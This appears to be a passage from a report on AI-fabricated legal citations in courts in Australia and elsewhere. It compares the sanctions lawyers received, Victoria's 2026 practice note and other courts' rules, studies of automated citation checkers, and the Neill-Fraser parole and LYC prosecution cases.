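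Neilson (2026) reported in *$9k penalty for lawyer’s ‘unacceptable’ use of AI* that the court identified the AI use in both documents and that the lawyer admitted it only when the court asked him. He withdrew the costs submission in May. He also missed two hearings about the costs and sent nobody in his place.

The lawyer accepted that his use of AI had cost the minister money but wanted to pay no more than $1,500. Judge Simone Bingham ordered him to pay $9,600 and his client $6,700, according to Carolino (2026) in *FCFCOA sanctions lawyer for improper genAI use in migration case*. She believed he was sorry and unlikely to do it again, but considered this a clear case for a personal order. She also reprimanded him publicly by naming him in her reasons and orders.

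Bingham objected to having to use the court's resources to check a lawyer's citations. The extra work had delayed her decision on costs, and the minister's lawyers had to respond to a document that its author later withdrew. Neilson describes AI as only part of the reason for the order, so the sum does not reflect the 11 false citations alone.

### GR's lawyers

No regulator has published any disciplinary action over GR's case. As of 3 December 2026, the Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner's list of public statements included one about *Dayal* but none about GR. Investigations can be confidential, so one may have taken place without a public statement.

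### Whether similar conduct has been treated alike

Five factors recur in judges' reasons: how senior the lawyer was, what they knew of the rules, how candidly they responded, whether they repeated the mistake and whom it harmed.

| | GR | *Dayal* | *Re Walker* | *Dey* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seniority | King's Counsel | Principal of a firm | Principal of a firm | Principal of a firm |
| Candour | Admitted the errors the same morning | Gave no copies, but discussed AI when the judge asked | Replied next morning, still relying on an irrelevant case | Admitted AI use after the court asked; missed two hearings |
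| Repetition | False legislation in the replacement | None known | None known | False cases in two documents |
| Harm | One-day delay for a child awaiting a verdict | Hearing delayed | Little, as the client dropped the request | Delay and extra costs |
| Rules | Guidelines 15 months old | Court had no AI guidelines | Unaware of guidelines | Court's AI practice direction came later |
| Outcome | Public criticism | Referral, then limits on practice | Reprimand | $9,600 and public reprimand |

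*Dayal* and *Re Walker* are the most alike. Both solicitors ran firms, cited four false cases, used research tools they didn't understand, apologised and promised to do better. The solicitor in *Dayal* lost the right to run his firm, while Rizkallah, the solicitor in *Re Walker*, received a reprimand. The false list in *Dayal* did more harm because it disrupted a hearing, but the solicitor had paid for that. He also had a better excuse, since his court had not yet issued guidelines on AI, while Rizkallah had overlooked her court's.

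The Board may have known something about "Mr Dayal" that it did not publish. Otherwise, the outcomes most likely differed because the two cases took different routes. A regulator that controls licences has to decide whether someone should be running a firm, whereas Moore considered what penalty would be proportionate for one set of submissions. If the route explains the difference, a judge's decision to refer a lawyer can affect that lawyer's livelihood more than the contents of the false document.

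Barristers have also fared differently. Moore sanctioned Rizkallah but not the barrister who had amended and returned her draft. In *Mertz & Mertz (No 3)*, a family law appeal from late 2025, documents prepared with AI named a King's Counsel and a second barrister. Mondaq's *AI in the courtroom* reports that the lawyers filed amended versions without identifying the changes. When the court asked, the solicitor said that a paralegal had used AI without her knowledge, but the court did not accept this as an excuse.

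The solicitor in *Mertz* agreed to pay the other side $10,000, according to LEAP, the company whose software the solicitor in *Dayal* had used. The court also referred the solicitor and two barristers based in Victoria to their regulators, according to Lawyers Weekly's *A failure to scrap convictions, Lehrmann’s loss and bullying accusations* (2025). Those referrals are hard to reconcile with the lack of any sanction for the barrister in *Re Walker*, although he had not signed the submissions.

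*Mertz* is also the best comparison for GR's case. Both involved a King's Counsel, invented authorities and a replacement document, but only the court in *Mertz* referred the barristers. Part of the difference is that Nathwani told the court within hours that the citations did not exist, whereas the lawyers in *Mertz* did not point out what they had changed. The outcome in *Mertz* suggests that seniority does not protect barristers from referral.

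GR's lawyers look worse than the others for repeating their error, because they knew that AI had invented material in their first document when they sent the second. It is unclear whether the lawyer in *Dey* knew about his first six false authorities when he filed the next five. Yet GR's lawyers received the mildest response in the table. GR's need for his lawyers could justify delaying a decision about discipline until after the verdict, but it doesn't explain why Elliott made no referral in his judgment.

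Other federal judges have referred lawyers over a single document. In *Valu*, the 2025 migration case, the solicitor's barrister argued that the solicitor was already deeply embarrassed and that reopening the matter would teach other lawyers nothing new. The minister asked the judge to follow *Dayal*, and the judge referred the solicitor, as Hearsay's *Senior Practitioner Referred to Regulator for Incorporating Fake AI Generated Decisions* recounts. A week after the GR judgment, Neilson (2025) reported in *‘Legal principles are not slogans’* that a judge had referred a Western Australian lawyer over four citations and ordered him to pay costs, even though he had refunded his client in full.

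The restrictions in *Dayal* would make little sense for a barrister such as Nathwani, because Victorian barristers are self-employed and don't run firms. A regulator that wanted to restrict a barrister would have to suspend them or impose other conditions, such as training or supervision.

### Deterrence and disclosure

The main argument for penalties is that lawyers are otherwise tempted to skip the checking. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the more time AI saves a lawyer, the more manual checking the lawyer has to do, so the net benefit is often negligible. If so, a lawyer who uses AI for research gains much only by checking less than they should, and a likely penalty would outweigh that gain. Yuvaraj does not measure this effect, and the argument fits legal research better than tasks such as shortening a draft.

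Courts have openly relied on deterrence. Moore pointed to the many recent judgments criticising lawyers over AI, including the one in GR's case. In October 2025 the South Australian Employment Tribunal (SAET) announced that it had referred a lawyer to the Legal Profession Conduct Commissioner (LPCC) for citing three invented SAET decisions. SAET's *Referral to the LPCC for the citation of fake cases* (2025) warned the profession that the tribunal would not tolerate such conduct.

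The evidence that penalties work is weak. The lawyer in *Dey* filed five false authorities more than six months after the Board had acted against "Mr Dayal", in a document opposing a penalty. In England, Abishek Kumar answered disciplinary charges over a criminal conviction with AI-generated false citations. He also used AI for the email in which he apologised and explained himself, and that email contained more wrong citations.

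Dino's *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (2026) reported that the tribunal struck Kumar off the register of foreign lawyers in September 2026. The tribunal considered either the conviction or the false citations enough to justify this. The penalty was far heavier than any the Australian lawyers above received. Canadian tribunals have also imposed larger sums. In June 2026, Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reported a $31,150 costs order, which an expert called the highest in Canada, in favour of Ontario's regulator, the Law Society of Ontario.

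Penalties can't deter people who don't know they are taking a risk. Rizkallah said she was unaware that her tools invented cases, and Kumar said he had not heard of the problem. Training may do more than punishment for such lawyers, and the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Promoting awareness and education to support safe use of AI* calls on courts and professional bodies to provide it. Published penalties may still help warn other lawyers, because a colleague losing his firm is more memorable than a set of guidelines.

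New cases don't prove that deterrence has failed, though. More lawyers now use AI, so the number of false citations could rise even if each user became more careful. By late 2026 the Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner was citing research that more than half of lawyers used AI, up from 37% in early 2025. There is also no record of any false citations that penalties prevented.

The opposing argument is that heavy penalties make lawyers hide mistakes that courts depend on them to admit. Some lawyers have been evasive. Those in *Mata v. Avianca* filed excerpts from invented judgments, and Neilson (2026) reported in *Disciplinary referral for lawyer caught using AI* that a Queensland solicitor ignored a Victorian judge's requests to explain a fake citation.

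The English firm Keoghs describes another case in *Immigration solicitor found using fake AI generated case citations again*. Keoghs asked the opposing solicitors for copies of cited cases it couldn't find. They resisted, then blamed secondary sources, and tried to withdraw the whole appeal once Keoghs said it suspected AI. This is an opponent's account, and it isn't clear in any of these cases that the lawyers were motivated by fear of discipline. They may have been embarrassed, afraid of losing the client or unwilling to believe that the cited cases were fake.

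The cases also can't show whether leniency leads more lawyers to admit mistakes. In GR's case, *Dayal*, *Re Walker*, *Dey* and *Mertz*, the lawyers admitted the problem only after the court had started asking about it. A lawyer who corrects a document before anyone notices is unlikely to appear in a disciplinary judgment, so such corrections may be common or very rare.

*Dayal* could discourage lawyers from admitting their mistakes. The solicitor apologised, paid the other side and told his insurer, but still lost his firm. *Re Walker* is more encouraging, because Moore explained how Rizkallah's prompt apology counted in her favour and her careless first reply counted against her. The Board could reduce this discouragement without lowering its penalties by publishing similar reasons, including what a lawyer who had concealed the same mistake could have expected.

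## The court rules written in 2026 and whether they would have prevented it

In 2025 and 2026 Australian courts rewrote their rules to stop false citations before they reach a judge. On 14 May 2026, nine months after the GR judgment, the Supreme Court of Victoria replaced its 2024 guidelines with a practice note, SC Gen 25. Lawyers who followed its checklist would have found the errors in both versions of the GR submissions. The note does much less to prevent the prosecution's mistake, which was to approve a document without checking its sources. It also drops an expectation in the old guidelines that might have helped.

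### The Law Reform Commission's report

SC Gen 25 developed from the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria's Courts and Tribunals* (2026). The report is dated October 2025 but did not reach Parliament until 3 February 2026. It contains 30 recommendations and eight principles, including accountability, privacy and human oversight. The Commission preferred principles to detailed rules because AI changes quickly.

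In its chapter on court users, the Victorian Law Reform Commission used GR's case to illustrate the risks of writing submissions with AI. It mentioned the made-up legislation in the revised submissions and quoted Elliott's demand for independent and thorough verification. It said "a defence lawyer" had used AI, which is more specific than Elliott's account. It noted that the prosecution had agreed to the submissions, but none of the chapter's recommendations deals with joint documents.

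The Commission recommended one set of guidelines for all Victorian courts and VCAT. They would cover civil and criminal cases and apply equally to lawyers, witnesses and people representing themselves. They would include a checklist for verifying AI-written submissions, taken from the courts of Singapore. The Commission advised against requiring people to disclose AI use in submissions, but wanted the guidelines to state that a court can ask them to disclose it.

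The Commission left the courts to choose between guidelines and a practice note. It thought a practice note might become better known, since fewer than a third of the lawyers surveyed had read the guidelines. Neither has the force of law, but the Supreme Court expects lawyers to know and follow its practice notes, and it may consider a failure to do so when it manages a case or decides who pays costs.

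### What SC Gen 25 requires

The Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) took up most of this. Its note lets people use AI to prepare court documents if they comply with its rules, of which these matter most here:

| Paragraph | Rule |
|---|---|
| 6.1 | Court users are responsible for the content of their documents, whether or not they used AI |
| 6.7 | Lawyers who rely on unverified AI output may face a referral to the regulator and a personal costs order |
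| 7.4(c) | Users should verify that references exist and support the point, and that quotations are accurate and come from the source named |
| 7.4(e) | Asking an AI tool to confirm AI-written content is not sufficient verification |
| 7.6 | Users must be prepared to identify the AI-written parts of a document and explain how they verified them |

The note covers every document filed with or provided to the court, so it would have applied to the revised submissions that Nathwani emailed to the associates. The Commission had recommended that the note expressly mention criminal cases. It does not, but it applies to "all Court users", so it almost certainly covers criminal cases.

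The checklist in paragraph 7.4 follows Singapore's almost word for word. The Victorian court added one useful sentence, which lets users verify AI-written content against original source material held inside an AI tool. A lawyer can therefore read a judgment in a research product that includes a chatbot, but can't rely on the chatbot to confirm that the judgment exists.

Paragraph 6.7 is a warning and gives the court no new power, since judges were already referring lawyers and ordering them to pay costs.

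SC Gen 25 also improves on the Supreme Court of Victoria (2024) by leaving out its suggestion that specialised legal tools were likely to be more reliable than general ones.

### The new rules applied to GR's case

The defence checked only the initial citations. Paragraph 7.4(c) rules this out because it covers "any references to case law, legislation, textbooks or articles". It also covers "any extracts or quotes", which would include the false quotations from the minister's speech and the Commission's 2014 report.

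The checklist applies only if someone has used generative AI, and a barrister who receives a draft from a colleague may not know whether they did. Paragraph 6.1 still makes the barrister responsible for the document, but it gives no instructions on what to check. In GR's case somebody on the defence side did know about the AI, so a clearer rule would have helped mainly by making it plain that a few checks were not enough.

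The note applies less clearly to the prosecution's failure. SC Gen 25 makes court users responsible for "their" documents, and Elliott's demand for an explanation from both sides suggests that both are responsible for joint submissions. But the note doesn't mention joint documents, so prosecutors who didn't know that AI had been used could easily think the checklist didn't apply to them.

Under the 2024 guidelines, parties were ordinarily expected to tell each other how they had used AI. SC Gen 25 does not include this expectation. Its paragraph 6.2 only requires users to be careful that their use of AI doesn't mislead other participants about the work done or the content produced. In this respect, the new rule would have done less to alert the prosecution than the guidelines in force at the time.

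The checklist also applies to replacement documents, so following it would have exposed the made-up legislation in the replacement. But SC Gen 25 does not require lawyers who have filed false material to do anything extra when they file again, such as marking their changes or confirming in writing that someone has checked every reference.

Paragraph 7.6 could help if the court uses it early. Suppose the associates had replied to Nathwani's first admission by asking which passages came from AI and how the defence had verified them. The defence would have had to go through the whole document before replacing it, and would probably have noticed any false legislation left over from the first version. If the false legislation first appeared in the second version, the court would have had to ask again. In 2025 the court demanded an explanation without any such rule, but only after the revised version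 had arrived.

To answer such questions, lawyers need a record of which passages came from AI, and that record has to stay with the draft as it passes from solicitor to barrister. The note doesn't expressly require lawyers to keep such a record.

### Rules in other courts

Queensland's rule would have fitted GR's case best. The Supreme Court of Queensland's *Accuracy of References in Submissions* (2025), issued less than six weeks after Elliott's judgment, says written submissions must end with the name of the person who takes responsibility for them, not just the name of a law firm. Lawyers who put their name to a document, or allow someone else to do so, are telling the court that they have checked that its references are accurate and relevant. Whoever argues the case in court also becomes responsible for the written submissions.

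These duties apply whether or not anyone used AI, so they bind even a lawyer who doesn't know where a draft came from. The first GR document reached the court unsigned. The Queensland rule would have required someone to put their name to it first, and that person might have asked who had looked up the cases.

The rule doesn't require a name from each side on joint submissions, so the prosecution could still have relied on the defence to check the citations. Lawyers can also sign without checking, as one did in *Mata v. Avianca*. Even so, signing a document makes it harder for lawyers to assume that a colleague has checked it.

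Other Queensland courts have adopted the direction, and the Queensland Industrial Relations Commission's *Accuracy of References in Submissions* (2026) applies the same approach to employment cases. People without a lawyer have a lighter duty in Queensland, where they must "endeavour" to be accurate, but New South Wales holds them to the same obligations as lawyers (Hearsay, 2025).

The Federal Court of Australia issued its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) on 16 April. If someone has used generative AI to prepare a document, the court expects the person responsible for it to have confirmed that the authorities exist and support the argument, that the evidence cited exists, and that any chronology is accurate. The note warns that AI may invent quotations but doesn't list their accuracy among these checks.

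The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia, which heard *Dayal*, followed with a *Practice Direction* on 29 May. Under it, people must not assume that a tool is accurate because it is a paid or private product. The solicitors in *Dayal* and *Re Walker* had both relied on software their firms used for legal work. The court also said it won't accept a lack of understanding as an excuse for careless use.

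The County Court of Victoria issued its own note within days. According to law firm Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI in Court proceedings* (2026), the note's verification rules and warnings about referral and costs closely match those in SC Gen 25. The firm credits the Commission with shaping the rules of all four courts. That is clearly true of the two Victorian notes, but the Federal Court cites the Commission's report only in a footnote about private AI tools, and the family court lists other sources for its definitions.

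Chief Justice Bell's *Use of Generative AI* (2025) opened a review of New South Wales's stricter practice note on 17 November 2025 and gave lawyers until 18 December to comment. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of Australian court rules, still described the note as "currently under review" on 9 June 2026. Courts kept adopting the note during the review. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2026) applied it, along with any later amendments, from 12 January.

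For written submissions, the rules compare like this:

| | When the duty to check references applies | Who vouches for them | Must the document disclose AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, February 2025 | If someone used generative AI | The author, in a statement in the document | Yes, in effect, through that statement |
| Queensland, September 2025 | Always | A named individual | No |
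| Federal Court, April 2026 | If someone used generative AI | The person responsible for the document | Only if the court requires it |
| Victoria, May 2026 | If someone used generative AI | Court users generally | No, but the court may ask |
| Federal family court, May 2026 | If someone used generative AI | Court users generally; signing or filing implies accuracy | No, but the court may ask |

Lawyers already have a general duty not to mislead a court, so the first column shows only when each rule adds specific checks.

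### Permission or prohibition

None of these courts bans AI from written submissions. The dispute is mainly about evidence, because New South Wales forbids lawyers to use generative AI to write the content of witness statements. Lawyers Weekly's *Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive Gen AI rule* quotes Chief Justice Bell as "unapologetic" about being more cautious than other courts. He was concerned about the integrity of the information judges use to find the facts, though he accepted that better technology might address some of this concern.

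The Victorian Law Reform Commission heard similar arguments that witnesses may defer to a program's wording, and that the suggested words may then alter what they remember. The Victorian Bar wanted a ban on generative AI in witness statements and urged particular caution in criminal cases. Lawyers have always helped witnesses draft their statements, but Professor Michael Legg argued that using AI is different because lawyers owe duties of candour and honesty and a program does not.

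Those who favour permission reply that lawyers already write statements in words a witness would never use, and that cross-examination can expose this. AI can also help people who can't afford a lawyer. The Commission heard from the federal family court about a man with limited reading and writing skills who had repeatedly failed to produce a usable statement of claim. He then used ChatGPT, told the court so, and produced one clear enough for the case to go ahead.

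Allowing AI in submissions seems better than banning it, since anyone can check a cited authority against a public source. The case for banning AI-written evidence is stronger, because a witness's memory cannot be checked that way. A ban on AI in submissions might not have prevented the false citations in GR's case, since it would have worked only if everyone on the defence side had obeyed it, and they had not followed the milder rule that already applied.

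### Whether lawyers should always disclose AI use

The Commission received divided advice on disclosure. VCAT's preliminary view was that everyone should have to disclose any use of generative AI in submissions and evidence. The Victorian Bar agreed about submissions and wanted authors to certify that they had verified the content. In the regulator's 2025 census, 68% of lawyers thought they should have to disclose AI use in litigation. Canada's Federal Court already requires a declaration.

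The Supreme Court of Victoria told the Commission that disclosure was unnecessary, because a judge needs submissions to be accurate and helpful, however the lawyer wrote them. Others pointed out that AI is now part of ordinary software such as Word, so people may use it without knowing. If every document carried a disclosure, judges would soon stop noticing. The Commission accepted these arguments and recommended disclosure on request, which is also Singapore's rule.

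The court is right that disclosure doesn't make a document accurate, but it can prompt other people to check. In GR's case, it might have prompted the prosecution to do so. The judge's staff didn't need a disclosure, because they looked up the sources anyway.

Most of the objections could be avoided by a narrower duty that required a party to disclose substantial AI drafting only when asking the other side to adopt a document as its own. Judges would not receive many routine declarations, and the other side would learn of the risk before agreeing. None of the 2026 rules discussed here contains such a duty. Queensland avoids the dispute by requiring a named lawyer to vouch for the references, however they were found.

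### Whether AI may check AI

The argument for human checking is that an AI tool may confirm that information is accurate when it isn't, a weakness the Federal Court describes in its practice note. A lawyer who asks a chatbot whether its own citation is real may get another prediction rather than a check. Asking a different model is somewhat better, but that model may have the same gaps in its knowledge, especially on an obscure point of Victorian law.

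Automated checkers that search databases are a different matter. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, report these results for GPT-5 when it could search legal databases and the web:

| Type of error | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 97.1% |
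| The case does not support the point | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not word for word | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The last figure is much lower than the 53% in their paper on the same research. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the lack of official page numbers in free American databases, which should matter less in Australia, where courts number the paragraphs of their judgments. GPT-5 also found more than ten citation errors that human authors had left in briefs filed before AI was widely used.

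A checker this accurate would very probably have caught the invented judgments in the first GR document. It would have been less reliable at catching the false quotations. If a document contained three, and the tool had an independent 82.6% chance of catching each, it would catch all three 56% of the time (0.826³). It is even less clear whether it would have caught the made-up legislation, because the test covered only citations to cases.

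These results support using automated checkers as an extra safeguard. New South Wales allows this as long as AI is not the only check, and the federal family court takes much the same position on fact-checking and proofreading. Under SC Gen 25, which is worded more strictly, "one AI tool cannot be used to confirm" another's content. A sensible reading is that a Victorian lawyer may use a tool to look for errors but can't treat a clean result as verification.

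Liu and colleagues also suggest that courts screen documents when people file them. GR's solicitors filed the first version on 5 August, and an automated check could have flagged the invented judgments that day, a week before the associates asked for copies. SC Gen 25 would not prevent courts from running such a check, because it binds court users. Separate guidelines from the Supreme Court of Victoria let judges and their staff use approved AI tools to help with legal research, but they may not use generative AI to decide cases.

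Lawyers could also become less careful if they came to rely on the court's screening. Courts would need to treat a citation flagged by the screening as seriously as one flagged by a judge's associate.

### What checking costs

All these rules rely on lawyers spending time checking. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that this time may cancel out most of what AI saves. He reasons that a model has no grasp of whether its statements are true, and that users often can't see how it reached an answer, so they can't judge its reliability from its reasoning. Because lawyers must stand by the accuracy of everything they produce, they have to verify all of it. He presents his overall conclusion as a hypothesis and accepts that AI can be useful in some contexts.

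In Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practising lawyer replied that checking is part of the job. The lawyer argued that lawyers already review juniors' memos and partners' drafts, and that improving a decent draft takes less time than starting from nothing. The lawyer also accused many litigators of citing cases they haven't read, and said AI had exposed an old problem. The lawyer criticised Yuvaraj for offering no measurements of working time, but supported their own claim about time saved with only a passing reference to a study.

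A reader replied below the article that an invented case creates a new kind of work. Lawyers who take a case from a textbook know that it exists, but those who search for an invented one may spend a long time confirming that it doesn't.

The disagreement turns on what one compares AI with. Careful lawyers read the cases they cite whether or not they use AI, so that reading isn't an extra cost. The extra cost is the work of discovering and replacing what AI got wrong. Suppose that AI saves three hours on an outline with eight citations, after the lawyer has read every case, and that each false citation takes an hour to detect and replace. The average net saving is then 3 − 8p hours, where p is the share of citations that are false:

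| Share of citations that are false | Average time saved |
|---|---|
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o model) | 2.9 hours |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 2.5 hours |
| 25% (GPT-3.5 models) | 1 hour |
| 37.5% | None |

The hours are invented for illustration, and the first three error rates come from the drafting test by Liu and colleagues. On these assumptions, Yuvaraj is wrong about ordinary research with recent models but could be right about research on obscure points, where most of the authorities a model cites may not exist. The calculation leaves out real cases that AI omits, which a lawyer can find only by redoing the research.

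Law Journal Newsletters (2026) calls for light checking of low-stakes work and heavy checking of core legal work. *From Process to Evidence* lists a lawyer's options when checking is expensive: decline the task, do it without AI, use AI only for the parts that are easy to verify, pay for a full check, or verify what can be verified and accept some risk on the rest. But where independent checking is possible, as it is for citations, the lawyer has to do it.

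GR's lawyers could not have relied on that last option, because anyone with access to a legal database could have checked their authorities. Lack of time doesn't explain much either, since they sent the document to the court almost a day before the deadline.

### Whether any rule has reduced false citations

No published study appears to have measured whether any of these rules reduced false citations. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI Fake Law and Fallout* (2025) found that reported cases involving AI accelerated during 2025, although the New South Wales note had been in force since February. More than 78% of the Australian cases came from people representing themselves, who are not affected by a threat to refer lawyers to their regulator.

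The number of cases involving false AI-generated citations has also kept rising in the United States, among both lawyers and people representing themselves. Liu and colleagues quote an Indiana federal court, which said in February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct".

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) says that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because penalties have made it riskier not to. It cites an American court's sanctions and another's order that lawyers certify their AI use. These examples show that courts have imposed penalties and duties, but not that lawyers check more as a result.

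Rising numbers don't prove that the rules have failed, either, because the use of AI is also growing. A fair test would compare the share of filings that contain a false citation before and after a rule took effect. Courts could estimate this share by checking every reference in a random sample of filings, instead of counting only the cases that somebody noticed. A comparison with a state whose rules had not changed would help separate the effect of the rule from improvements in the AI models.

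A simpler measure would be the percentage of lawyers who have read SC Gen 25, with 29% as the benchmark to exceed. The Victorian Law Reform Commission warned that guidelines are useless without education and training.

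## Other criminal cases and the number of false citations found by courts

The 2026 practice notes apply to documents filed in court. In two criminal justice cases that came to light later that year, one in Tasmania and one in England, officials relied on nonexistent court decisions when making their own decisions, before any judge was involved. Both errors lasted much longer than those in GR's case. Researchers have collected well over a thousand court decisions about AI hallucinations, but these collections can't show how often lawyers file false citations.

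### The parole conditions in Tasmania

In 2010 a jury convicted Susan Neill-Fraser of murdering her partner, Bob Chappell, who had disappeared from their yacht in Hobart the year before. She has always said she is innocent. Her appeals have all failed, the last major one by two judges to one in 2021. SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026) recounts this history. She left prison on parole in October 2022 after serving 13 years.

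Late in 2024 Susan Neill-Fraser asked her parole officer whether she could discuss her case, according to Novaknown's *Court Invalidates Susan Neill-Fraser’s Parole Speech Ban Backed by Nonexistent Cases* (2026). That December the Parole Board of Tasmania added a condition forbidding her to tell any media outlet that she was innocent or wrongly convicted. The Human Rights Law Centre, a Melbourne legal organisation, challenged the condition in the Supreme Court of Tasmania in April 2025. A month later the board replaced it with one that also covered social media, podcasts, written statements and messages passed on by other people. The board said it wanted to spare Chappell's family further distress.

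The board had relied on a "rationale document" in which its secretary cited court cases in support of the restriction and gave examples of similar conditions elsewhere. The court heard that the cases did not exist and the examples were hallucinations, according to The Queenslander's *Murderer's 'gag order' lifted after AI error discovered* (2026). Neill-Fraser's lawyer told the court that the secretary had used AI to prepare the document. The Human Rights Law Centre said the state had accepted that the authorities were "likely AI-generated hallucinations". The published accounts don't identify a tool.

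Invented examples are especially persuasive to parole board members considering an unusual limit on someone's speech, because they will want to know whether other boards have imposed one and whether courts have allowed it. The document appeared to contain both answers.

Neill-Fraser's lawyers searched for the cases, could not find them and told the court in August 2026. The board withdrew the condition on 25 August. Pulse Tasmania's *Parole board lifts media gag order on convicted murderer Susan Neill-Fraser* reported that day that the withdrawal resulted from the legal challenge, but did not mention false cases. On 15 September, Justice Stephen Estcourt declared the condition invalid, and the state did not oppose this.

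He gave three grounds: the board had denied Neill-Fraser procedural fairness, which normally means a fair chance to respond before a decision; the restriction was legally unreasonable; and it was too uncertain. SmarterArticles points out that, read literally, the restriction might have stopped her lawyers from speaking publicly about a new appeal on her behalf.

The false cases were not a separate ground for lifting the order. The Queenslander wrote that the order was lifted after the discovery that it was "based on fake AI information". That sequence is correct, but the description makes the ruling sound narrower than it was. Two of the grounds, unfairness and uncertainty, would probably have applied even if every cited case had been real.

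However, the unfairness helped the false cases go undetected. If the board had shown Neill-Fraser the document and invited a response, her lawyers could have looked up the cases before the restriction began.

It is less clear whether the false cases caused the restriction. According to The Point, her lawyer told the court that the document "argued forcefully" for the restriction, and the state accepted that the board had relied on the document. But the board also had a separate reason, the distress of Chappell's family, and it widened the restriction after she sued. It might well have imposed a similar restriction without any case law.

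She lived under the two conditions for about 20 months. The Guardian reported that breaking them could have sent her back to prison for the seven years left on her sentence. Her silence may have started earlier, for a different reason. Novaknown notes a January 2024 report by the public broadcaster ABC that her parole conditions prevented her from speaking about her case at a rally, although the board's 2022 decision to release her lists no special media restriction.

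Tasmania's Attorney-General, Guy Barnett, said he would ask the board to explain itself, and later announced an independent investigation of its professional standards. The Justice Department said it would review whether AI had informed other parole decisions. The board dealt with 724 matters at 31 meetings in 2024–25, about 23 per meeting. With that workload, members can hardly look up every case in every document, so they have to trust the person who prepared it.

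The parole board imposed the restriction and a court struck it down, but *'Please explain' after AI fabricated case law used in Neill-Fraser gag order* (Augustine, 2026) incorrectly called it "court issued". The board is an independent authority, so rules for people who file documents in court did not cover the secretary's document when he wrote it for the board.

### The prosecutor in England

Two High Court judges decided the English case, *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), on 29 October 2026. LYC is a 14-year-old boy facing prosecution over something he allegedly did at 11. The High Court's *LYC -v- The Director of Public Prosecutions (anonymity order)* (2026) prohibits anyone from identifying him. His lawyers had asked the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, to reconsider its decision to charge him.

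On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided to continue prosecuting a boy, and made a written record of the decision. The record referred three times to *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, supposedly a Court of Appeal judgment. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the CPS did not disclose the record until 7 October to the boy's lawyers, who then discovered that the judgment did not exist.

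In a witness statement of 15 October, the prosecutor called the citation an error and said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real 2009 decision. In that case the House of Lords held that Parliament had abolished an old defence for children under 14 who did not understand that what they did was seriously wrong. The boy's lawyers replied that *R v JTB* did not contain the legal propositions in her record either, and that those propositions contradicted CPS guidance and were wrong in law. They asked to add this to their challenge as a fifth ground.

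The judges recorded that both sides agreed *R v J* does not exist. They called the prosecutor's explanation of how she came to rely on it "unsatisfactory", but held that this did not affect the outcome. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) quotes their reasoning that the challenge depended on whether the principles in the written record were wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance, whatever source the prosecutor had given for them. The boy's barrister accepted that several of the principles were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others and dismissed the whole challenge.

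The judges didn't explain where the citation came from, and the judgment doesn't mention AI, according to Bot Mutiny. The AI explanation comes from The Guardian, which reported on 3 November that it "understands" the prosecutor got the case from an AI answer generated during an internet search. The CPS said on the record only that the error came from "conducting legal research using the internet". The two accounts are consistent, since search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the results. AI is the most likely explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than in GR's case, where the defence admitted using AI.

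Headlines about the case also blur what the prosecutor did. In Rose's headline, the CPS put a fictitious case before the High Court, and in The Guardian's, a prosecutor cited one to it. The judges read the citation only as part of the record of a decision the prosecutor had made six months earlier, and nobody asked them to follow *R v J*. In that respect the error was less dangerous than the one in GR's case, where the lawyers offered the judge invented decisions as a guide to his own powers. But it was also worse, because the prosecutor used the false case while deciding whether a child should stand trial.

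Brian Flanagan, a legal academic at Maynooth University in Ireland who studies judges' use of AI, told The Guardian that this was "a serious failure", and that such errors are different when the professional works for the state. The judges' answer is sound on the point they had to decide, because a false citation beside a correct legal principle doesn't make the prosecution unlawful. But it didn't explain where the citation came from. In GR's case, Elliott had required both sides to account for the false material, and the defence disclosed its use of AI within hours. The English judges criticised the explanation they had, and Rose reports no sign that they would take further action.

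It was also the second such error by the CPS that year. In an extradition case, CPS lawyers opposing two appeals had cited two authorities that do not exist, to show that courts still followed the reasoning in a 2008 House of Lords decision. A junior barrister then copied both citations into another document, the Law Gazette reported. The false citations went unnoticed at the permission stage, when a judge decides whether an appeal may go ahead, but were discovered before the full hearing. Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks these cases, wrote that the case showed how such errors can cascade, according to Legal Futures.

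The CPS admitted the mistake in a letter of 3 March 2026. It reviewed its processes, reminded lawyers in its extradition unit of their duty to be accurate and circulated the lessons more widely. The prosecutor in the boy's case compiled her record seven weeks after that letter, and it is unclear whether the lessons had reached her by then.

### How the two cases differ from GR's

| | GR | Neill-Fraser | LYC |
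|---|---|---|---|
| Who relied on the false authority | Defence lawyers, with the prosecution's agreement | A parole board, on its secretary's document | A senior prosecutor |
| Where it appeared | Submissions to a judge | A document supporting parole conditions | The record of a decision to prosecute |
| Who caught it | The judge's associates | The parolee's lawyers | The boy's lawyers |
| How long it stood | One week for the first version, less than a day for the second | At least 15 months | About five and a half months |
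| What it cost | A one-day delay | A part in restricting her speech for up to 20 months | Extra argument, with no effect on the result |
| Evidence that AI was the source | The defence's admission | Accepted in court as likely | Press report; not in the judgment |

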